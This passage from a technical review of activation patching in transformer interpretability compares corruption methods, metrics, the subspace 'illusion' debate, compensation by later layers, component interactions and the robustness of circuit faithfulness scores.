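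When logit difference was the metric, noise and replacement corruption detected the same five heads. Changing the corrupted token affected which heads were detected far more than changing the corruption method did. KL divergence missed both Negative Name Movers in this experiment, so it isn't a reliable substitute for logit difference when looking for heads that hurt performance.

Zhang and Nanda advised trying corruption on different tokens whenever a prompt contains several that matter. A researcher who corrupts only one may identify the heads that handle one kind of information but wrongly conclude that the other heads do nothing.

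### Later evidence on noise

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) compared adding noise to images with replacing them in BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. Each replacement differed from the original in one main respect, such as showing a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. Restoring MLPs in the middle layers had clear effects with the replacement images, whereas only the last MLP layers stood out with noise. Images altered by an image generator gave much the same pattern as the natural pairs, so the result doesn't depend on one set of photographs.

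Golovanevsky and colleagues concluded that noise was unreliable, partly because earlier studies had found middle layers to be important. But one of those studies, by Meng and colleagues, had itself used noise, so agreement with it is an odd reason to reject noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite Zhang and Nanda as having demonstrated that noise can give illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda had only raised that possibility.

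Corruption methods differed less in another test on images. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the images given to the model Qwen3-VL-4B with random pixels, then repeated the experiment with plain black and plain white images. After the researchers restored the activations at the text positions in all layers, accuracy on questions about relations between objects was 94.9% with random pixels, 95.1% with black and 94.7% with white. On recognition, it was 81.9% with random pixels and 91.7% with either plain colour. The test is limited because all three methods remove the whole image, and because restoring every layer at once can't show whether noise shifts the apparent location of an effect.

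Noise also has to be strong enough. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly. They wrote in 2024 that researchers no longer used noise corruption much, though *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still combines it with logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda's main objection to noise was that it pushes the model outside the range of inputs it was trained on. Symmetric replacement reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence, but the patched run still combines activations from two sentences. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that many common interventions produce activations outside a model's natural range.

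But unusual activations are not always misleading. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. These were inactive on all the normal test prompts but could switch on when an intervention disturbed the model. Turning them off again showed which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of a hidden pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of a patched activation's unusualness did worse than chance at identifying these false successes, because the misleading activations tended to be closer to natural ones.

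In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one specially trained type of intervention on subject–verb agreement. Liu and Chen could not reliably detect false successes in which each neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination was abnormal. The results are somewhat reassuring about patches between real prompts in GPT-2 and Pythia, but they don't show whether Gaussian noise is safe, because Liu and Chen did not test runs with noised embeddings.

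### Later evidence on logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda still trusted logit difference most when metrics disagreed, because what a component adds to the residual stream translates almost directly into a change in the logit difference.

They also described a serious flaw in the logit difference, which a patch can raise by damaging the model. If a corrupted run favours "Rome" over "Paris" by 4 logits and a clean run favours "Paris" by 6, a patch that wipes out any preference between the two brings the difference to 0. This closes 40% of the gap without supplying any information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately.

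*Test, then Route* (2026) uses a similar check. It records whether a patch flips the model's choice between two answers, but counts a flip only if those answers together have at least 30% of the probability. A patch that spreads the model's predictions over unrelated tokens therefore doesn't count. The study also reports the normalised logit difference, but doesn't apply the check to it.

Comparing the right answer with only one wrong answer may also be too narrow. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) used questions with four options and compared the change in the right answer's logit with the average change over all four, on the grounds that some components support the right answer by lowering the logits of the others. A standard logit difference includes only one wrong answer, so it misses any fall in the logits of the other two.

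Conmy and colleagues' results favour KL divergence for automated searches, because their program discarded the Negative Name Movers when it used logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same heads with logit difference by looking for large effects in either direction. Logit difference can therefore reveal harmful heads, provided that the search doesn't remove a component whenever doing so improves the score.

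The choice of metric doesn't always matter. In *Weight Patching* (2026), KL divergence and a measure based on the model's internal activations highlighted nearly the same heads and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison covered one task about capital cities, relied on judging plots by eye, and did not include logit difference.

### Limits of the study and of symmetric replacement

Zhang and Nanda tested left-to-right language models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger models and other architectures to later work. They also left open whether patching corrupted activations into a clean run would give the same results as denoising.

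In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by their effects in each patching direction and compared the rankings. On the IOI task, the rank correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swapped the names symmetrically and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Zhang and Nanda's findings may therefore carry over to the other direction when the two prompts are very similar, but there is less reason to expect this when the prompts differ more.

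Symmetric swaps produce close agreement, but they can hide the role of the Induction heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched corrupted activations into the clean run, all four Induction heads ranked outside the top 26 with symmetric swaps, but one of them, head 5.5, ranked second with unrelated names. A symmetric swap still contains a repeated name, so it may leave what these heads do largely unchanged, while unrelated names remove the repetition.

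Zhang and Nanda did detect head 5.5 with symmetric replacement, though they patched in the other direction. They also changed only the second "John", so that the other of the two earlier names was repeated. If the other study exchanged the names throughout the sentence, the repeated name would have stayed in the same position, which could explain why the head disappeared from its list. Because "symmetric replacement" can describe prompts that test different things, researchers need to report exactly which tokens they changed.

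Suitable pairs are also hard to construct outside simple tasks. Li and Janson point out that each new task requires someone to decide what should change and what should stay the same, and that some general behaviours may have no good pair. Even a well-made corrupted prompt may contain useful clues, because it shares most of its words with the original.

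## When a patch misstates a component's role

Even with suitable prompts and a sound metric, an experimenter can draw the wrong conclusion about a component. The patch may affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, other components may make up for the one that changed, or the component's effect may depend on the state of the others.

### Opening an unused pathway

Most patches replace a component's whole output. Researchers can also replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, as in distributed alignment search, which finds the direction by training. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model doesn't use that direction, and called this an interpretability illusion.

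A hypothetical layer with two neurons is enough to produce this error. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 when Mary comes first in the prompt and −1 when John does, but later layers ignore it. Neuron 2 would affect the answer if its activation changed, but its activation is 0 on every prompt. Neither neuron therefore plays any part in the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of neuron 1 "disconnected" and that of neuron 2 "dormant".

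To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter measures how far the two activations extend along *v* and adds the difference:

patched activation = *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*)*v*

Let *b* be the activation in the run that receives the patch, and *a* the activation from the other prompt. Suppose *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (−1, 0), and *v* is the diagonal between the two neurons, (1, 1) ÷ √2. The difference *a* − *b* has a component of √2 along *v*, so the patch adds √2 *v* = (1, 1) to *b*.

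| What the patch replaces | Activation after the patch | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | None |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | Changes it |

The difference exists only in neuron 1, but the diagonal patch moves half of it into neuron 2, giving neuron 2 a value that no prompt produces. The answer then changes as if the layer had encoded the order of the names. Swapping both neurons together avoids this problem because it inserts a pair of values that occurred together.

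Real MLP layers have enough dimensions for many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads the stream, so its neurons vary with the signal, and its output matrix can write in any direction, including the one that carries the signal.

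To test for the illusion, they split a direction into the part that the output matrix ignores and the remainder, then patch along the remainder alone. If the effect disappears, the original patch depended on the ignored part, which cannot influence the output.

### Name order and facts

Makelov and colleagues tried this on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where the output of the S-Inhibition heads determines whether the Name Movers avoid the first or the second name. They looked for a single direction that carries this position information. They swapped activations between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names reversed. The right answer is "Mary" in both, but a patch that transfers only the position should make the model answer "John".

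They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested each direction on new names and a new template. Both locations lie between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference (%) | Prompts answered "John" (%) |
|---|---|---|
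| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test, which removed the part that the Name Movers' queries cannot read. Other evidence also supported this direction. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different values to it depending on the order of the names, and it closely matched the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1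 is a perfect match).

The MLP might instead contain two genuine signals that normally cancel, which a patch along one direction would separate. Makelov and colleagues could not rule this out but considered it unlikely. They trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, added the change it produced to the real MLP's output, and got an even larger fall in the logit difference. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful patch there reflects the layer's place in the network. Using 100 dimensions instead of one did not solve the problem either, since the logit difference fell by 62% with the trained dimensions but by 17% after the researchers removed the disconnected parts.

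One test of factual recall used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knew, with a direction trained for each pair at the last token of the subject. Patching along these directions often changed the model's answer to that of the other fact. Patching the whole MLP, or only the part of each direction that can affect the MLP's output, almost never did.

This bears on the finding by Hase and colleagues that ROME can insert a new answer at nearly any layer, regardless of what causal tracing shows. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch along one direction in an MLP, there is a ROME-style edit that changes the MLP's output at the patched token in the same way. Conversely, they approximated real ROME edits by removing each activation's component along a chosen direction, scaled as needed. The two interventions behaved very similarly in layers 20 to 35. Without the disconnected part, every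 rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This is not a flaw in ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but it is another reason not to treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted that such directions are common but denied that they are illusions. They argued that these directions reflect how a network represents information, and that an interpretability method should be able to find them.

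Their main argument concerns a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output equals *x*. The third value carries the signal. If *x* is 1 and the experimenter patches the third value from a run with an input of 5, the output becomes 5. If the experimenter instead patches the first two values along their diagonal, the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5, although neither of those values normally contributes to the output.

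Wu and colleagues applied the test for illusions to the third value, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the faithful one. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculated that patching along the remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction that carries the signal fails the test.

The calculation is flawed because the patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and the remainder has a length of only about 0.45. When the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives exactly 5 and the faithful direction passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their case. The diagonal direction then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction and every rescaled remainder lies along it. The example therefore shows that the test cannot distinguish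 the two directions in this network, which is a weaker objection than the one Wu and colleagues made.

Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels are arbitrary in such a simple network, since rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal take over the role of the third value. They replied that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which have recognisably different functions.

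Wu and colleagues also questioned the IOI evidence. They argued that the patching had failed to find anything, because the patch made the model answer "John" on only 4.2% of prompts, while they routinely see success rates of around 85% in their own work. They also pointed out that the fall in logit difference can look large when nothing of substance has changed. For example, if a patch reduces the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

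That example has little bearing on these prompts, where the average logit difference was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues also note that four heads write the position signal, so one component may contribute substantially without reversing many answers. But the low success rate limits the practical danger, because a researcher who required most answers to change would not have mistaken the MLP for the location of the signal.

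The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that success in this test shows only that some patch can make the model return the other answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts. They would train on many examples and test on new ones. The objection matters less for the comparison with ROME, which also fits each edit to a single fact.

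When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got the expected answer on about 70% of swaps in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. The two groups therefore agree on the measurements and on which location holds the position signal, but disagree about whether a pathway that becomes active only under intervention counts as part of the model's structure. Geiger worked with both groups, as Kadu and colleagues list him as an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

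The unused pathway is misleading to someone who wants to know how the model handles ordinary prompts, whatever the pathway is called. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, through which all the information at a position has to pass, and checking which components write to and read from each one.

### Compensation by later layers

Patching a whole component avoids dormant directions inside it, but the rest of the model can still respond to the change. Wang and colleagues saw this earlier in the IOI circuit, where Backup Name Movers took over from the Name Movers. *The Hydra Effect* measured it across a larger model, a 32-layer version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 factual prompts.

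McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. They measured the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits, and the total effect by replacing that output with values from other prompts and letting the later layers recompute. This ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The total effect should therefore be at least as large as the direct one, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

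Later layers were compensating for the damage. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributes 2 logits in the intact model would then seem to contribute only 0.6. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers changed their contributions.

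Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, might have caused GPT-2 to develop backup components. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still developed them, so dropout can't be necessary.

The ablation result still correctly measures how much the model loses, but it misleads a researcher who takes it as the component's contribution to the intact model. McGrath and colleagues warn that this can happen in automated searches, which rank components by the effect of removing them. The model may even compensate best for the loss of its more important components.

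### Effects that do not add up

Compensation is one case of a wider problem, which is that the effect of one component can depend on the state of another. Four runs are enough to measure this for two components, A and B. The experimenter records the score with both clean, with only A replaced, with only B replaced, and with both replaced, then calculates

interaction = (both replaced) − (only A replaced) − (only B replaced) + (both clean)

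The interaction between components A and B is the effect of replacing B when A has already been replaced, minus the effect of replacing B when A is clean. If it is zero, replacing B has the same effect in both situations. In the invented examples below, the scores with neither component replaced, only A replaced, and only B replaced are the same from one example to the next, so only the run with both replaced can distinguish the examples.

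| Case | Both clean | Only A replaced | Only B replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B backs up A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| B depends on A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Replacing B alone always lowers the score by 1 point. Once A has changed, replacing B lowers the score by 1 point in the first row, by 4 in the second, and not at all in the third.

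Backup occurs in the Greater-Than task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in "The Curse of Multiple Mediators", ablated early MLPs in GPT-2 small and measured how strongly the model preferred correct year endings. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction was −0.216.

### Interaction with the rest of the model

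The main analysis applies the same calculation to one component and everything that bypasses it, such as the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The four runs are then the familiar clean, corrupted, noised and denoised runs.

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

Rearranging this gives (clean − noised) − (denoised − corrupted), which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. The two effects therefore differ by exactly the amount of the interaction.

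Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on how much the component's output differs between the two prompts, how much the bypassing information differs, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four runs. If either difference is zero, or if the later layers simply add the two influences, the interaction is zero. This explains why noising and denoising rank heads so similarly when the prompts differ by one word. They offer the same explanation for the close agreement Vig and colleagues found for attention heads after changing a single pronoun.

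The table gives average effects on the logit difference for five heads in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the corrupted prompt in each pair had three unrelated names.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
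| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

Head 9.9 ranks first among all 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising. Head 9.6 falls from second to 142nd, so an experimenter who used only noising would conclude that it harms performance. The rankings differ because a Name Mover restored in a denoising run is the model's only source of "Mary", while other heads can still supply the name in a noising run.

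The Induction and S-Inhibition heads show the reverse pattern, because directing the Name Movers' attention to "Mary" has no effect when the corrupted prompt lacks that name. Using either method alone would miss part of the circuit.

These figures are averages, and the effects varied widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its average.

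Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe denoising as measuring the "pure" effect through a component and noising as measuring that effect plus an interaction. This is partly a matter of naming, since one could equally start from the noising effect and describe denoising as that effect minus an interaction. The experiments don't show that denoising is the better measure, and the researchers don't recommend ranking components by it. They suggest reporting the interaction as a separate result, because its sign and size provide some information about a component's function.

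But a head's interaction with the whole model doesn't identify which other component is responsible. Only patching groups of heads together showed which heads responded to the loss of the Name Movers. Ablating the three Name Movers changed the noising effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 by at most 0.02. These are three of the Backup Name Movers that most resemble Name Movers, but they don't appear to stand in for them, even though their interactions with the whole model were negative. Head 10.2 had a smaller interaction with the whole model, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were ablated.

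The same problem affects whole circuits. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is disabled.

Interactions of this kind may be rare in the artificial models that researchers use to check their methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers compiled from known programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. A search method that does well on such models may therefore not have been tested on interactions.

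### A direct test on two heads

Kadu and colleagues asked whether the measured effect of a Name Mover still holds after an S-Inhibition head changes. They couldn't test this by patching one head at a time, because the Name Mover recomputes its output whenever an S-Inhibition head changes. They therefore added two runs in GPT-2 small. In one, they changed the S-Inhibition head but held the Name Mover at its clean value. In the other, they gave both heads chosen replacement values.

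They paired each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of the three Name Movers on three prompts. Of the 36 combinations, 31 ran without error and varied enough in score to analyse. For each one, they tested 256 joint states, using replacement outputs from 32 other prompts. They also moved the outputs part of the way towards these replacements, or beyond them.

In the median combination, the root-mean-square departure from additivity over the 256 states was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. A root mean square is a kind of average that gives more weight to large departures. The largest departure in a single state was much larger, with a median across combinations of 17.4% of the typical effect and a maximum of about 0.30 logits.

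Kadu and colleagues had chosen this analysis after seeing the data, so they preregistered a second test. It used 24 new prompts, three from each of eight IOI templates. For each template, the median departure had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of effects the Name Mover showed across all its replacement values. All eight templates met both criteria.

The first criterion was lenient, since 0.10 logits is about 14 times the median from the earlier data. The second was more demanding, and the templates scored between 0.519% and 0.882%. But measuring against the range is still generous, because the range includes exaggerated replacement values. In the earlier data, the range was typically 6.47 times the Name Mover's typical effect, so 1% of the range would be about 6.5% of that effect. One combination in the second test departed by 6.86% of the range.

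The registered plan also compared these pairs with control pairs, in which an early head with no known role in the task replaced the S-Inhibition head. All 281 usable combinations from the published circuit had interactions more than ten times the numerical noise in the calculation, but only 111 of the 268 control combinations did. Because most of the control effects were too small to measure reliably, Kadu and colleagues left the comparison unresolved and continued to call the whole result exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads were in layers 7 and 8.

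### Why the result may not carry over

Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output in all four runs, so their near-additive result covers only how the rest of the model combines the outputs of the two heads. In the circuit, S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and fixing the Name Mover's output removes that influence. A researcher therefore can't expect to predict the joint effect of two ordinary patches on these heads by adding their separate effects.

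The interaction may also be small because the Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10 of a 12-layer model, which leaves few later layers where the two outputs could combine nonlinearly. Components in earlier layers have more layers after them, and the early MLPs in the Greater-Than task did interact.

Even within the IOI circuit, other pairs of heads behave differently when they can recompute their outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating S-Inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by Negative Name Mover 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits. Using the intact model's figure after ablating head 8.6 would overstate the effect of head 10.7 by a factor of two.

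Analyzing single patches more elaborately cannot replace runs that patch heads together. Kadu and colleagues fitted a model with interaction terms to data from patching one head at a time, then used it to predict the interactions they had measured. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction. That assumption worked well for these heads, but the single patches could not have shown that it would.

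## Advice on interpretation and tests of circuit scores

The same component can look essential or irrelevant depending on whether the experimenter starts from the clean or the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy circuits in their 2024 guide to patching. Nanda had made the same point more briefly in his 2023 post on attribution patching.

### Two toy circuits

In both the AND circuit and the OR circuit, components A and B feed into component C, and only C feeds the output. C is 1 in the AND circuit only when A and B are both 1, and in the OR circuit when at least one of them is. In this example, all three components have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

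| Circuit | Denoising A or B alone | Noising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | C stays at 0, so nothing changes | C falls to 0, so the behaviour breaks |
| OR (either is enough) | C rises to 1, so the behaviour returns | C stays at 1, so nothing changes |

Patching C changes the output in all four cases. Noising therefore finds every component of the AND circuit, while denoising finds only C. The reverse is true for the OR circuit.

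Denoising A and noising B both leave these circuits with A at 1 and B at 0, so the output is the same. The results look different because the experimenter compares that output with the corrupted run when denoising and with the clean run when noising.

In the OR circuit, A is sufficient to restore the behaviour but not necessary to maintain it, while in the AND circuit it is necessary but not sufficient. A report that A "matters" is therefore incomplete unless it states the direction of patching.

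In a language model, an AND structure can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR structure can arise when one head backs up another. Heimersheim and Nanda expect backup heads to hide a component only partly, as in Chinchilla, but the IOI circuit's Name Movers can be ablated without reducing the logit difference.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a search method on these toy cases. They added a third type of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately, so that patching in either direction detects them. Their method searches for a circuit in both directions and sorts the edges by which search found them:

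- noising only: AND
- denoising only: OR
- both: ADDER

They tested the sorting on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. The results matched the gate labels. Removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one.

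Removing the combined circuits from the model also did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. But when run on their own, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage of the combined circuits hard to demonstrate. The labels also depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of edges. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. Few real components are likely to fit one type exactly. Name Mover 9.9, for example, had an effect under both noising and denoising, but the effect under denoising was much larger.

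### What a successful denoising patch leaves out

In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

Noising shows that the model depends on the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring just the head's output or just the embedding of "Peace" doesn't help, because the other is still corrupted. The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of all the earlier steps, so restoring it alone brings back the answer.

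Denoising a component at the end of a long computation can therefore fully restore an answer. Similarly, when patching individual paths, an experimenter needs to denoise only two to restore "Prize", the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron. Preserving "Prize" while noising everything else requires leaving three paths clean, because the path from the head to the neuron now matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit.

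"How to use and interpret activation patching" recommends different prompts for exploring a model and for confirming a hypothesis. When exploring, experimenters patch one component at a time, and they should change as little as possible between the two prompts to narrow down what each component tracks. Small changes also help because denoising tends to detect too few components and noising too many. To confirm a circuit, experimenters noise everything outside it at once. The prompts should then vary everything the circuit supposedly handles, since the test would miss a component that processes an unchanged feature.

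### Metrics and claims

Heimersheim and Nanda, who prefer logit difference, compared several metrics in one experiment on GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 but barely reflected changes at other layers. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference corresponded to a sharp rise in probability. The log probability then levelled off, because it can hardly increase once the model strongly favours the right answer, even if that answer's logit keeps growing.

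Measuring rank or accuracy can make one component seem solely responsible for an answer because it happens to push the answer over a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against these metrics in exploration but consider them suitable for confirming a circuit, when researchers often want to know whether the model still gets the answer right. They suggest calculating several metrics each time, since the forward pass accounts for nearly all the computation.

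An activation patching result applies only to prompts like those in the experiment. A circuit that passes a confirmatory test is sufficient for the behaviour, but a smaller circuit may also be sufficient. A score is more impressive when the circuit is small. Recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components is better evidence than recovering 90% with 10%.

Nanda's 2023 post distinguishes explanations that are too specific, which cover only a narrow set of prompts, from incomplete explanations, which miss part of what happens on the prompts they cover. His example of a too-specific explanation is the IOI circuit, whose heads might do something quite different in other text. His example of an incomplete explanation is the standard account of induction heads.

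### Six choices behind a circuit's score

A confirmatory test usually ends in a single faithfulness score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined how much that score depends on the circuit and how much on the test. They identified six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model. Four of them arise in any patching experiment: the granularity of the units, the replacement value, the direction and the token positions. With a circuit, the experimenter can ablate a component at every position or only where the circuit doesn't include it. The other two choices are:

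- Nodes, edges or paths. Ablating a node changes what a component sends to every later component, and ablating an edge changes what it sends to one of them. Ablating a path changes only what travels along one complete route from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left paths out of their experiments.
- Circuit or complement. The experimenter can patch the circuit itself or everything outside it.

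This last choice and the direction together determine what a good circuit should do.

| Direction | Patching the circuit | Patching everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Noising | The behaviour should disappear | The behaviour should continue |
| Denoising | The behaviour should return | The behaviour should remain absent |

Researchers can test how well a circuit reproduces the full model either by denoising the circuit or by noising everything else. But denoising the circuit's components also sends their clean outputs to later components along edges outside the circuit. Noising every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

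### Changes in the IOI score

For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' measure, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

logit difference recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name) ÷ (model's logit for the right name − its logit for the wrong name)

A circuit that favours neither name scores 0%, and one that favours the wrong name scores below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% after mean-ablating nodes outside the circuit. They treated each token position separately and took the averages over ABC prompts.

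| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablating edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablating at every token position | Lower |
| Repeated name comes first instead of second in the opening clause | Higher |
| More ABC prompts in the average | Higher |
| Taking a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Substantially higher |

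Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score from 87% to close to 150%. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so an edge test at those positions represents their hypothesis best. The node test left in place connections outside the proposed circuit, so the 87% included their positive and negative effects. Some of these connections must have been lowering the score, since removing them raised it.

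The lower scores under resampling agree with what Variengien had found with causal scrubbing.

Averaging over about four prompts reproduced the 87%, and averaging over more gave higher scores. Miller and colleagues suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards them. If so, part of the circuit's apparent shortfall came from a noisy estimate of the mean.

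Averaging the logit differences before computing the percentage recovered can give a different score from averaging each prompt's percentage, because some prompts have a small logit difference even in the full model. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 3 and 3. Both averages are 3, so the circuit recovers 100%. Scored separately, the prompts give 300% and 60%, which average 180%. On real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, and even among the middle half of the prompts, the scores could span 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

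Another case study used the Sports Players circuit, which earlier researchers had found in Pythia-2.8B. The model has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing, while resample ablation gave 0%, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport and made the model name that sport. The circuit also scored 0% with resample ablation but did far better with mean ablation. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls facts, so this score doesn't refute their account. It shows how strongly a replacement value can push a model towards a wrong answer, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

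### How ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that these scores differ partly because the circuit must perform a different task in different tests. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The transformer outputs, at each position in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only each letter's position.

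If an edge carries only token positions, resample ablation with a prompt of the same length replaces its information with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the edge. Zero ablation deletes the positions, and the model fails. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, which the prompts alone don't determine.

This also changes how to interpret a result from the tests of ACDC. The program had done poorly on two compiled models when it used corrupted activations, because Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead defined them by the edges that resampling requires, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, as did two other search methods that they had adapted to work on edges.

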